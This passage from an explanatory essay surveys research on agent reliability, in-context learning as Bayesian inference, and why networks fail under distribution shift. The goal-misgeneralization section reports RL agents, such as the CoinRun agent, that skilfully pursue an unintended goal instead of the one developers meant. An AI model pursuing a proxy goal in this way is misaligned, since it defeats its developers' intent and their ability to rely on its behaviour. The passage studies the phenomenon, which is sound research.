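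Results for GPT-5, an earlier OpenAI model, also don't fit the idea that random mistakes simply accumulate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times. If random mistakes gave every run a 50 per cent chance of success, all six runs would have the same result on only about 3 per cent of tasks. The agent's failures seem to depend more on what a task requires than on chance.

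This is good evidence against the general claim that errors must overwhelm any agent on a long task. No network contains an exact model of the computers and software it works with, yet these agents often do hours' worth of skilled work. But the worst-case theorems show only that errors compound in some environments, and success in others can't refute that. A long horizon at a 50 per cent success rate also doesn't imply high reliability. If fatal mistakes occur at a constant rate, an agent with a 16-hour horizon would succeed 99 per cent of the time only on tasks that take people less than about 14 minutes.

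METR's tasks also favour agents, because they are self-contained, they have clear goals, and a program can score the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. In a test environment, an agent can usually undo a bad edit and run the program again. When an agent sends payments or deletes customer records, a single wrong action may be as hard to recover from as the car's fall from the cliff.

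## Is learning from a prompt Bayesian, and what happens on unfamiliar tasks?

A language-model agent often first encounters its task in the prompt, after training. If the prompt contains a few examples, the network can often pick up the pattern without any change to its weights. Researchers call this in-context learning, and many of them describe it as Bayesian inference with the training tasks as the prior. If they are right, a task missing from training is also missing from the prior, and a network could fail on it as misspecified Bayesians do. Whether SGD itself acts like a Bayesian is a separate question, since any training method might produce a network that treats its prompt as a Bayesian would.

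### Why training on many tasks favours Bayesian predictions

Suppose a network trains on a million sequences of coin flips. Half come from a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time and half from one that lands heads three quarters of the time, and the sequences aren't labelled by coin. About 219,000 sequences begin with three heads, of which 211,000 come from the second coin and 8,000 from the first. The next flip is heads in 73 per cent of them, so the network minimizes its log loss by predicting heads with probability 0.73 after three heads.

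Bayes' rule gives the same answer because the sequences that begin with three heads already come from the two coins in the posterior ratio of 27 to 1. The network only has to learn a frequency, which it can do without representing the coins or their probabilities.

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, give the general argument. Suppose training picks a task θ with probability P(θ) and then draws a sequence τ from that task. The expected log loss of a predictor π is

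$$-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\sum_\tau P(\tau\mid\theta)\ln \pi(\tau) \;=\; -\sum_\tau P(\tau)\ln \pi(\tau), \qquad P(\tau)=\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,P(\tau\mid\theta).$$

This is lowest when π equals P, the Bayesian mixture of the training tasks. Each task's prior weight is its share of the training data, so the ln(1/w) bound limits the ideal network's extra loss on any task in the mix. Ortega and colleagues state that their setup assumes realizability, so the result doesn't cover a prompt whose task was never in the mix.

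Trained networks can come close to this ideal. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) trained networks with memory on prediction tasks and on bandit problems, where an agent chooses between options with unknown payouts. The networks behaved much like Bayes-optimal agents. The internal computations of the two were also similar, in that one could approximately simulate the other.

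Prompts often look unlike the training text, even when the task is familiar. A biography might give a person's name, nationality and occupation, while a prompt might list "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and end with "Marie Curie was". Biographies rarely jump from a nationality to another person's name. Xie, Liang and colleagues studied this problem in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They assumed that a hidden concept generates each training document, and that the examples in a prompt share one such concept.

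They proved that a perfect predictor of the training documents will identify the prompt's concept if each example provides more evidence for it than the unnatural transitions between examples can cancel. Suppose each example favours the right concept over a rival by 3 nats on average, and the transitions cancel at most 1 nat per example. The odds then grow by a factor of at least e² per example, so even odds become about 500 million to one after ten examples. But the proof assumes "well-specification", meaning the prompt's concept is one of those that generated the training documents.

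The proof also assumes that the network has learned the training distribution exactly. Wakayama and Suzuki (2026), in *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference*, drop this assumption. For squared error, they divide the expected error into the network's distance from the Bayesian predictor and the uncertainty that even the Bayesian predictor would have after seeing the prompt. They bound that distance for a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention.

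More training data shrinks one term of that bound, but another shrinks only as the network learns more features. For a problem with eight inputs and a target of modest smoothness, halving the second term takes about 23 times as many features. A small network may therefore be unable to compute the Bayesian answer even for familiar tasks. Wakayama and Suzuki allow the inputs in the prompt to have a different distribution from those in training, which adds an amount proportional to the difference to the bound. The tasks must still come from the training mixture.

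### A slope that training left out

A small example shows what an ideal in-context learner does when the task is missing. Suppose that training contains only two tasks, in equal numbers. In one, y equals x plus noise, and in the other, y equals −x plus noise. The noise is normally distributed with variance 1. The prompt then shows a single example, with x = 1 and y = 3. This point is 2 units from the first line and 4 from the second, so the odds in favour of slope +1 are

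$$\frac{e^{-2^2/2}}{e^{-4^2/2}} = e^{6} \approx 403.$$

The learner predicts that the next y at x = 1 will be 0.995. If the prompt keeps showing y = 3 at x = 1, each example multiplies the odds by another 403. After nine examples, the odds are about 10²³ to one, and the prediction is even closer to 1.

If the slope really were +1, nine examples would fit the line this badly only about once in 25,000 tries, so a statistician would suspect that something was wrong. But Bayes' rule compares the two slopes only with each other, and slope −1 fits far worse, so the learner becomes more certain of +1.

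A learner with a standard normal prior over slopes predicts 3n/(n + 1) after n such examples, which is 1.5 after one example and 2.7 after nine. If the true slope is 3, its predictions converge to the truth, while the two-slope learner's loss stays about 2 nats per example above the lowest achievable.

The broader prior gives less accurate predictions when the true slope is +1. After nine examples at x = 1, the normal-prior learner's average squared error, excluding the noise in y, is 0.1, while the two-slope learner's is below 0.01. Training on the two slopes therefore favors the two-slope learner, which can't learn a slope of 3, and the training loss wouldn't reveal this problem.

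Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on a larger problem of this kind. Each task was a linear rule with ten weights. The first weight was 3 in half the tasks and −3 in the rest, and the other nine came from a normal distribution. On new tasks from this mixture, the network's errors almost exactly matched those of the Bayesian predictor, whatever the number of examples. The weights implied by the network's predictions were also almost identical to the Bayesian ones.

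In another experiment, they trained networks on wave-like functions to see whether in-context learning favours simple, low-frequency waves. The networks favoured these waves only when they were more common in the training data, and showed no preference when all frequencies were equally common. In these cases the training mix worked as the prior, so a network that behaves this way should fail on a slope missing from its training data, just as the two-slope learner does.

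### When a network stops matching its training prior

But networks can stop behaving like this when they are trained on enough different tasks. Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) drew a fixed list of linear rules from a normal distribution and trained a transformer only on rules from that list (*Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*). Each rule had eight weights, and each prompt gave up to 16 noisy examples. They varied the length of the list and tested the network on both listed rules and new rules from the same distribution.

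They compared the model's predictions with those of two Bayesian predictors. The first used the list as its prior, so it was optimal for the training data. The second used the whole normal distribution as its prior, so it was optimal for new rules. This second predictor gives the same predictions as ridge regression, which fits a linear rule to the examples while penalizing large weights.

With up to about 64 rules in its training list, the network matched a Bayesian predictor that used the list, and did badly on new rules. With longer lists, it began to do better than that predictor on new rules. There was a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 rules. Below it, training on more examples of the same rules moved the network towards the predictor that used the list. Above it, more examples moved the network towards ridge regression, and it solved new rules almost optimally.

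The result is surprising because the list Bayesian still had the lower training loss, and because the network had many chances to memorize the rules. In a standard run with 32,768 rules, the network trained on each one about 3,900 times.

The departure helps because even a long list leaves large gaps. If each rule is a point in eight-dimensional space, a typical new rule is about 2.8 units from the origin and about 0.9 units from the nearest of 32,768 listed rules. Ridge regression can fit any rule, whereas the list Bayesian can only average listed rules and tends to settle on a wrong one as examples accumulate.

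Raventós and colleagues checked whether the network was just remembering the list imprecisely. They blurred the list Bayesian's prior by spreading probability a little around each rule, and chose the spread that worked best on new rules. At moderate list lengths, the network still did better.

The threshold was also much lower than the number of rules needed to cover the space. That number grows exponentially with the space's dimension, while the threshold only roughly doubled each time the number of weights doubled, from about 16,000 rules for eight weights to about 65,000 for 32. A smaller network had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 rules. Penalizing large network weights also lowered the threshold but made the predictions worse. These results suggest that limits on what a network can easily store help push it towards the general method.

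The network's behaviour is non-Bayesian, as the title calls it, only relative to a prior made up of the training tasks. The network came to resemble a Bayesian whose prior includes the new rules. A new rule is non-realizable under the first prior but realizable under the second, so we can't tell what a network can learn from a prompt just by listing the tasks in its training data. If the two-slope network had instead trained on many thousands of slopes from a normal distribution, it would probably have predicted close to 2.7 after nine examples.

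This is good evidence that networks can interpolate between training tasks, but weaker evidence about new kinds of tasks, because the new rules came from the same distribution as the listed ones.

### Why a network may generalize first and memorize later

Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (*In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, 2025) try to explain when transformers memorize and when they generalize. They trained transformers on linear regression, a classification task, and predicting the next ball drawn from an urn. In the urn task, the training draws came from a fixed set of urns. A memorizing predictor works out which of these urns the balls in the prompt probably came from. A generalizing predictor uses their proportions, adjusted slightly as in Laplace's rule.

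In all three settings, the networks mostly behaved like one predictor or the other. They memorized when there were few tasks and generalized when there were many. With an intermediate number, they generalized early in training and memorized later.

Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. Memorizing gives a lower training loss, but the network has to store every urn, whereas generalizing takes the same simple rule however many urns there are. The simpler strategy has the advantage early in training because the difference in loss has had little time to add up. That difference matters more as training continues.

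A simplified calculation shows why doubling the number of tasks can more than double the time before a network starts to memorize them. Suppose that storing 1,000 urns adds a complexity penalty of 10,000 nats and that memorizing saves 0.1 nats per training sequence. The savings exceed the penalty after 100,000 sequences. With 2,000 urns, the penalty doubles, and the saving per sequence shrinks because it is harder to tell which urn the balls came from. If the saving halves, it takes 400,000 sequences to outweigh the penalty, four times as many. In the experiments, too, the time before a network began to memorize grew faster than the number of tasks.

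Their model treats the network's output as an average of the two predictors, weighted by a posterior that changes during training. It has three free parameters and predicts the networks' outputs almost perfectly, including under training conditions they didn't use to fit those parameters. This is impressive evidence about these tasks, but the researchers had to supply the two predictors.

Networks can also develop strategies that combine the two. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) used a task that a network could solve either by recalling information stored in its weights or by learning from the prompt. In-context learning appeared and then gave way to a hybrid of the two methods, rather than to recall alone. The paper also found that strategies can help one another develop, which may explain why in-context learning appears even though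 another strategy eventually replaces it.

It is unclear whether a network trained on enough tasks will keep generalizing however long it trains. Raventós and colleagues trained some of their smaller networks for two million steps, four times the usual length. Networks above the threshold number of tasks kept moving closer to ridge regression, and the team inferred that they were learning in a fundamentally different way from networks below it. But Wurgaft and colleagues found that the time to memorization grows faster than the number of tasks, so the networks above the threshold might still switch to memorizing after more than two million steps.

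The intermediate case is the most worrying for developers because a network could pass a test on new tasks halfway through training and fail the same test at the end, even though its training loss improved throughout. Panwar and colleagues observed something similar in networks that first generalized to a wide range of tasks and later lost that ability.

### When the new task is of a different kind

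Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Can In-Context Learning Really Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Tasks?*, changed the form of the task. They trained three small transformers on functions of 20 inputs. The first was trained only on linear functions, the second on quadratic functions (weighted sums of the squared inputs), and the third on functions computed by small neural networks. They then gave each transformer examples of the kinds of function it hadn't been trained on.

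With enough examples, each transformer's error approached that of a model from its own training family fitted directly to the prompt. For instance, the transformer trained on linear functions behaved like linear regression even when the examples came from a quadratic function. Its error also peaked when the number of examples equalled the number of input variables, as in linear regression's double descent.

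These transformers came close to the best available member of their training family, but that member can be nearly useless on a new kind of function. The inputs were equally likely to be positive or negative, and squaring removes the sign, so the best linear rule for predicting a quadratic function gives every input a weight of zero. Wang and colleagues also found that adding more variety within the training family didn't help the transformers learn functions outside it.

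Panwar and colleagues report that sufficiently diverse training lets transformers handle function classes absent from training. This seems to contradict the previous finding, but the two may be compatible. They count linear functions with mostly zero weights as a different class from linear functions with normally distributed weights. A learner can move between those classes while still using linear rules, but it can't learn a quadratic function that way.

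A network may also do better than an exact Bayesian whose prior is wrong. In *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning*, Zhu, Oermann and Cho (2026) put information about the prior into the prompt by placing 20 datasets, each with 50 examples of a related task, before the examples of the target task. When the average weight of the related tasks was within the training range of −8 to 8, the network's predictions were almost the same as those of a Bayesian calculation that used the same datasets and a correct description of how they were generated.

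Outside the range, the Bayesian calculation was misspecified, because it gave zero probability to any average below −8 or above 8. With few examples of the target task, the network predicted better than the Bayesian calculation did. Zhu and colleagues suspect that the network had learned to extrapolate to averages it hadn't seen. The tasks were still linear, so this result doesn't conflict with the failures on quadratic functions. But it shows that a network trained to imitate a misspecified Bayesian calculation can predict better than a proof about that calculation would imply.

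### Do large language models learn this way?

All these networks were trained on artificial tasks, for which the researchers could usually calculate the exact Bayesian answer. Nobody can calculate it for a language model trained on a large part of the internet, but Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found a way to test for Bayesian behaviour without knowing the prior.

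The test uses data whose order doesn't matter, such as flips of a single coin. A Bayesian who knows this shouldn't expect to change a prediction, on average, after imagining more flips. Suppose that a learner using Laplace's rule has seen three heads in four flips, so the probability of heads is 4/6, or 2/3. If it imagines another head, the probability rises to 5/7, and if it imagines a tail, the probability falls to 4/7. Weighted by how likely each flip is, the average is

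$$\tfrac{2}{3}\cdot\tfrac{5}{7}+\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7}=\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

Statisticians call this the martingale property. Falck and colleagues motivate it with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a language model generates results for the other 50, those results shouldn't systematically change its estimate of how well the drug works, because they add no information.

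The team tested several models, including Llama-2, Mistral, GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. In one experiment, the prompt contained 50 flips of a biased or fair coin, and the model generated more. Over 25 new flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian, although GPT-4 often didn't. Over 100 flips, models fell outside that range more often. When the data were normally distributed numbers, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on short text records of patients' symptoms and diseases.

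Falck and colleagues also measured how quickly the models became more certain as the prompt grew. Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 gained certainty more slowly than a Bayesian would, and GPT-3.5 was overconfident with few examples. Mistral and the largest version of GPT-3 were closer to the Bayesian rate.

Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. Their results count against exact Bayesian updating on data whose order is irrelevant, but what follows from them is limited, partly because occasional errors add up over long runs. If a model has a 1 per cent chance of going wrong at each step, it has a 22 per cent chance of doing so at least once in 25 steps and a 63 per cent chance in 100. They recognize this problem, so they put more weight on short runs.

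The other is that the model may not assume the order is irrelevant. Lists of numbers in ordinary text often have trends, and a Bayesian who thought a coin was becoming more likely to land heads would rightly expect more heads later, and so would fail the test. A failure therefore doesn't show whether the model updates badly or has a prior that includes trends. The distinction hardly matters to the drug company, since the estimate is unreliable either way.

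Wang and colleagues tested the limits of in-context learning in Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. They assigned words to ten labels using a random linear function of the model's internal vectors for the words. Even with examples in the prompt, the model's accuracy was close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. It did much better when the prompt repeated the same word-label pairs, so that it only had to look up the answer. A small transformer trained specifically on the first kind of task could do it well, so the transformer architecture doesn't rule it out. But people given the same lists of words would probably see no pattern either, so the result is only weak evidence about more natural tasks.

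In another test, closer to ordinary use, Wang and colleagues prompted Llama-3-8B to give simple answers, such as antonyms, spelled backwards. The model tended to reverse the word in the question instead of finding its antonym and reversing that. They suggest that it chose the more familiar of two unusual tasks, as a learner confined to its training tasks would.

Earlier studies found that language models can classify text even when meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar" replace "positive" and "negative". Wang and colleagues showed that small transformers can acquire the same ability by training on similar tasks with many different labels, so a model that does this may not be learning a new task. Their transformers could handle labels they had never seen if the rule behind the labels was of a familiar kind. When the rule changed from linear to quadratic, they failed even if the right label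 was in the prompt.

The general lesson of the small studies, that variety in training matters as well as quantity, probably applies to language models, but the specific numbers almost certainly don't. A threshold of 16,000 to 33,000 tasks is meaningful when each task is a list of eight weights, but Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a large collection of text into tasks or measure their diversity.

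The claim that language models only choose among tasks they have seen is hard to test for the same reason. If a model succeeds at a strange task, someone can always suppose that its training text contained something similar. The claim would be easier to test if developers removed every example of some kind of task from a model's training text and then tried to teach the model that task through prompts.

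The language models in these tests are also old. Newer ones can write out their reasoning before they answer, and an agent with a computer can run a regression program on the examples in its prompt. The agent then no longer depends on what its network can compute in one pass, but it still has to choose what kind of function to fit. If it fits a straight line to quadratic data, the program will return weights near zero, however precisely it calculates them. Unlike the two-slope learner, the agent could plot the errors, see that the line fits badly and try a curve.

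## When a network fails in new conditions, was the truth missing or only not singled out?

A network can predict well on its training data, and on new data from the same source, yet fail when conditions change. One possible cause of failure under such a distribution shift is misspecification, where no function in the network's implicit class works in both the old and new conditions. Another is underspecification, where the class contains a function that works in both, but training found a different one that fits the training data equally well. Only misspecification is a failure of realizability, and a remedy for one problem may not help with the other.

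### Two small failures

Suppose that y equals x², and that a learner that can only fit straight lines sees examples with x spread evenly between 0 and 1. The line with the lowest average squared error is y = x − 1/6. Its typical error over that range is about 0.07, which someone could mistake for noise. But at x = 3 it predicts 2.83, while the true value is 9. More examples from the same range would not change the line. Examples spread evenly from 0 to 3 would give the line y = 3x − 1.5, which predicts 7.5 at x = 3, but its typical error over the data is nine times as large, about 0.67.

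In the second case, y equals x₁, and the learner predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In every training example, x₂ happens to equal x₁, so any two weights that add up to 1 fit perfectly, including the true rule, (1, 0). Gradient descent from zero changes both weights by the same amount at each step, so it ends at (0.5, 0.5), the perfect fit with the smallest sum of squares. If x₂ later equals −x₁, these weights predict 0 for every x₁.

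The result depends on the starting weights, because training never changes the difference between the two weights. A run that starts at (0.3, −0.2) ends at (0.75, 0.25) and predicts 0.5x₁ when x₂ = −x₁. A run that starts at (−0.2, 0.3) predicts −0.5x₁ for the same inputs. Both runs have zero training error. One extra example in which x₁ and x₂ differ would bring every run to the true rule.

Some failures fit neither description. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) cites a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied on the ink doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph didn't show, so even the best predictor of the training data would use the ink. But the network would be useful mainly before a doctor had marked anything. D'Amour and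 colleagues call this a structural failure. A network can fail this way even if it has learned the exact truth about its training data.

### Networks that differ only in their random seed

Networks trained the same way should share the same defects if the data favour a bad rule, but they may fail in different ways if the data don't single out one rule. D'Amour and colleagues looked for such differences by repeating training with different random seeds, which fix random choices such as the starting weights.

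They first illustrate the problem with an epidemic simulated from the same equations that the learner fits, so the hypothesis class contains the truth. Early on, infections grow at rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is how long people stay infectious. If the growth rate is 0.2 per day, the learner can't use the early data to distinguish β = 0.3 and D = 10 days from β = 0.7 and D = 2 days. In the standard model, about 30 per cent of the population is infectious at the peak with the first pair, but only about 4.5 per cent with the second.

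The team then trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on ImageNet. Their accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, the average was 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation was 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on altered ones.

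D'Amour and colleagues found similar variation in other applications. Ten copies of a network for detecting eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera not used in training than on the standard test. One hundred language-model classifiers were similarly accurate at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, but the correlation between their judgements about professions and the share of women in those professions ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

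This is strong evidence that ordinary test scores leave important behaviour undetermined. But the ResNet-50 copies lost about 56 points on average on pixelated images, and differences of a few points between seeds can't explain that. The shared loss could come from misspecification, or from a bias toward certain solutions that all 50 copies share because they have the same architecture and training method. Agreement between seeds doesn't rule out underspecification, since in the two-input example every run that starts from zero makes the same mistake even though the true rule is available.

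A larger network first trained on about 300 million images averaged 55.5 per cent on the same pixelated pictures. Much of the loss was therefore avoidable, but this network had more parameters and more data, so the comparison can't show which helped.

### Agents that skilfully pursue the wrong goal

In reinforcement learning, an underspecified agent may competently pursue a goal that its developers didn't intend. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a video game in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was the only source of reward, and in training it was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the team moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles but usually ignored the coin and ran to the end.

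Placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The network's design had not changed, so its implicit class already contained a policy that seeks the coin. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere in the level. This is better evidence that the agents had learned to seek coins, because the test positions went well beyond those in training.

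CoinRun also shows how comparing seeds can mislead. Langosco and colleagues found the same wrong goal across several seeds, presumably because running right is easier to learn than recognizing a coin. But each agent had an actor, which chose actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward, and these two parts could still disagree. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the actor went through it all 114 times it reached it, though the critic gave the highest value to standing just in front of the wall.

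How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. In a maze where the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the agent went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. When the researchers instead trained it with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner, the agent still relied on location unless the region was quite large. *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up named after the game, reports that an agent learned to seek the coin after further training on levels where the coin had been moved, without any information about rewards on those levels.

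Sometimes the training data don't determine which goal is right. Langosco's team trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem 89 per cent of the time. The goals "find yellow things" and "find lines" had earned the same reward in training, so one could be wrong only if the developers had intended the other.

### Why averaging over the possibilities can make things worse

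A Bayesian keeps every rule that fits instead of committing to one. In the two-input example, a Bayesian with independent standard normal priors on the weights also predicts 0 on average when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, but with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the Bayesian at least reports that the answer is very uncertain.

Bayesian averaging over neural networks can make the prediction itself worse. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues investigated why Bayesian averages that predicted ordinary images well did badly on altered ones, in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (2021). On heavily pixelated CIFAR10 images, the average was 44 per cent accurate, compared with 69 per cent for a single conventionally trained network.

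"Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift" explains the failure with pixels that are black in every training image, such as the corner pixels in a standard dataset of handwritten digits. The weights attached to these pixels have no effect on the training predictions, so the data don't constrain them. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights pushes them to zero, while a Bayesian posterior leaves them as random as they were in the prior. If noise later brightens the corners, these random weights affect the output.

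Suppose 100 such pixels go from 0 to 1 and their weights have a standard deviation of 0.1. The pixels then add a random amount with a standard deviation of 1 to the input of each unit in the next layer. In a linear model, these random amounts would average out to zero. But many networks use units that turn negative inputs into zero, so a unit whose input was 0 now has an average output of about 0.4.

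Izmailov and colleagues point out that the class contains a good solution, since the single network found one, but the posterior never narrows down to it. The ln(1/w) bound doesn't prevent this, because it applies to a learner that sees the right answer after each prediction, and the networks got no labels for the altered images. Izmailov and colleagues improved the results with a prior that keeps weights small in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. That works when the unused inputs are irrelevant, but in the two-input example the preference for small weights leads to the wrong rule.

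### Which repairs tell the explanations apart?

Developers can look for the cause of a failure by changing one part of training and checking whether the failure goes away. Increasing the network's capacity is the most direct test for a missing function, but the result can be hard to interpret. If the straight-line learner is given a squared term, it can recover y = x² exactly and predict correctly at x = 3. If it is replaced with a network that joins many straight pieces, the network can follow the curve closely between 0 and 1, but after its last bend it continues with a slope of about 2 and predicts about 5 at x = 3, where the correct value is 9. The network could follow the curve up to 3 if it had examples there, so the extra capacity has replaced misspecification with underspecification, and the agent still fails.

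Better results from a larger network are also ambiguous, because training may find a different function in the larger network even when the smaller one could have represented a good enough function. If both networks fail, they may both be unable to represent such a function, or training may not have found it in either.

Training the same network on more varied data is often more informative. If one set of weights then works in both the old and new conditions, as in CoinRun, the implicit class contained a good enough function from the start. If the network improves in the new conditions only by getting worse in the old ones, as the straight line did when its examples extended to 3, misspecification becomes more likely. But too little training, or too few examples of the new conditions, can have the same effect.

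Another test, which takes less compute, keeps most of the network fixed. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, studied Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds. In the training set, most waterbirds appear over water and most landbirds over land. An ordinary network classified 98.1 per cent of images correctly when each combination of bird and background was weighted by how common it was in training, but only 74.9 per cent for its worst combination.

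The team then discarded the network's last layer, which turns its internal features into an answer, and trained a new one on a small dataset with equal numbers of all four combinations. Accuracy on the worst combination rose to 92.9 per cent. In a similar test on hair colour in photographs of celebrities, where blond men made up 1 per cent of the data, accuracy on the worst combination rose from 46.9 to 88.3 per cent. The networks had already learned useful features but had given too much weight to misleading features.

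Even a network that had never trained on a mismatched bird and background recognized about 94 per cent of the worst group when the background was plain grey. But all the Waterbirds networks had trained on ImageNet first and may have learned to recognize birds there. In experiments without that earlier training, Kirichenko and colleagues used images with a simple digit in the top half and a harder picture below. If the digit always matched the label during training, the networks ignored the picture and got every mismatched example in the worst group wrong. With a new last layer, they could still classify the picture well if it showed another digit or an item of clothing, but they did less well with photographs of cars and trucks.

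When last-layer retraining works, the fixed features must contain enough information for the new task. When it fails, the right function may still be in the implicit class, because training the other layers could produce better features. Kirichenko's team tested how often ResNet-50 classifies images by shape when shape and texture conflict. The ordinary network did so 21.4 per cent of the time. Retraining the last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0 per cent, but training the whole network on them raised it to 81.4 per cent.

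The method also requires someone to know which feature is misleading and to collect balanced examples. On Waterbirds, the repair lowered overall accuracy from 98.1 to 94.2 per cent, because backgrounds do help to identify the birds in the original mix of images. The training data therefore partly justified the original network's reliance on backgrounds, so Waterbirds is a less pure case of underspecification than the two-input example.

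### Predicting orbits without the law of gravitation

Accurate predictions don't guarantee that a network has learned the process behind the data. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a 109-million-parameter transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions explained more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in the positions. They then trained it further to predict the gravitational forces and searched for a formula that fit its predictions.

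In Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses and inversely proportional to the square of the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and three of the formulas didn't include distance at all. It found Newton's law every time for a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities. The comparison may be somewhat unfair, because a planet's mass has very little effect on its own orbit, while the force on it is proportional to that mass. Even so, the transformer clearly hadn't based its predictions on a single law of force.

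Vafa and colleagues found a similar gap in networks trained on the board game Othello. When they trained such a network further to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong position that allowed the same legal moves as the right one. Its original training, which was to predict moves, had done little to make it distinguish between these positions.

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the network had failed with orbits. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own unrelated starting vector, so the network had to learn which bins were next to each other. Liu's team used continuous coordinates and added noise to the earlier positions during training, which made longer predictions more stable.

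The result then depended on how many earlier positions the network received as input. With 100, its internal values almost perfectly encoded the size and shape of the planet's elliptical orbit, as in Johannes Kepler's description, but encoded the force less precisely. With only two, they encoded the force almost perfectly and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because they show where the planet is and roughly how fast it is moving.

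The network represented gravitational force most clearly when Liu and colleagues narrowed its implicit class of functions by letting it see only the last two positions. A network that sees 100 positions could in principle ignore all but the last two, so it probably wasn't missing the functions that the more restricted network used. It fitted ellipses instead, and its predictions were more accurate because fitting a curve to many noisy points averages out some of the noise. Newton's law implies an elliptical orbit for a single planet around a star, so noise aside, the two methods should make different predictions only in other conditions, such as when a second star passes close by. Liu and colleagues speculate that a force-based model would handle unfamiliar cases better.

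### How much causal knowledge does robustness require?

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, prove that an agent with low regret under a large enough set of shifts must have learned an approximate causal model, which describes what would happen if someone changed each variable. They prove this by working out the model from what the agent would do under each shift.

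Suppose an agent earns one point for correctly guessing whether a hidden switch is on. The switch is on with probability p unless somebody forces it off, which happens with a probability q that the agent knows. The chance that it is on is (1 − q)p, and the best guess changes from on to off when this falls below one half. If the agent changes its guess at q = 0.375, then p must be 0.5/0.625, or 0.8. If the agent may have a regret of up to 0.02 points, we can only infer that p is between about 0.78 and 0.82. In general, when the regret is small, the error in the recovered model grows in proportion to it.

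The theorem has demanding premises. The agent must do well under every mixture of local changes, which set or alter a variable without reference to the others, including variables the agent can't observe. The best decision must depend on how the environment behaves, and the result excludes a negligible set of finely balanced tasks. Most importantly for agents, the decision must not affect the environment, so the theorem covers classification and prediction but not CoinRun, where each move changes what happens next.

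An agent without a causal model may do well under every shift it meets. But if its class contains no good approximation to the relevant causal relations, it must do badly under some shift in the large set that Richens and Everitt consider. This requirement is much less demanding than an exact model of the world, because the causal model only has to cover variables that affect the agent's success. In the two-input example, a learner that stays accurate under any change to x₁ and x₂ must in effect have learned that y depends only on x₁.

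### What a fast repair shows

ARC-AGI-3 is a recent test of agents in unfamiliar conditions. In its interactive environments, an agent has to work out the goal and how things behave. Its designers wanted tasks that are easy for humans and hard for AI (*ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Scores depend on how efficiently an agent uses its actions compared with people (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026).

Suppose agents do badly on a test of this kind, and a few months later an agent built on a newer model does well. Because the models differ, the improvement could come from a larger implicit class, better training or practice on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that even carefully built static benchmarks can become vulnerable to overfitting once training data targets them.

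Suppose instead that the same model scores higher with a different harness, the software that connects a model to the environments. The gain would require a different agent but not a different network, because the harness affects what information reaches the network at each step, and the two together may be able to do things the network can't do alone.

If developers can quickly repair an agent by changing its weights, that is only weak evidence that the truth was in its class. The straight-line learner can also be repaired quickly, even though no straight line equals x². If it trains only on inputs between 2.9 and 3.1, it arrives at a line close to 6x − 9, which stays within 0.01 of x² throughout that range. But at x = 0.5 the repaired line predicts about −6, when the true value is 0.25. A developer who tested it only near 3 would think the problem was solved. Testing the repaired weights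 in the old conditions would reveal the mistake, and testing them between 1 and 2.9, where neither training set has examples, would show whether the repair had produced a more general rule.

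## What if the world is always bigger than the network?

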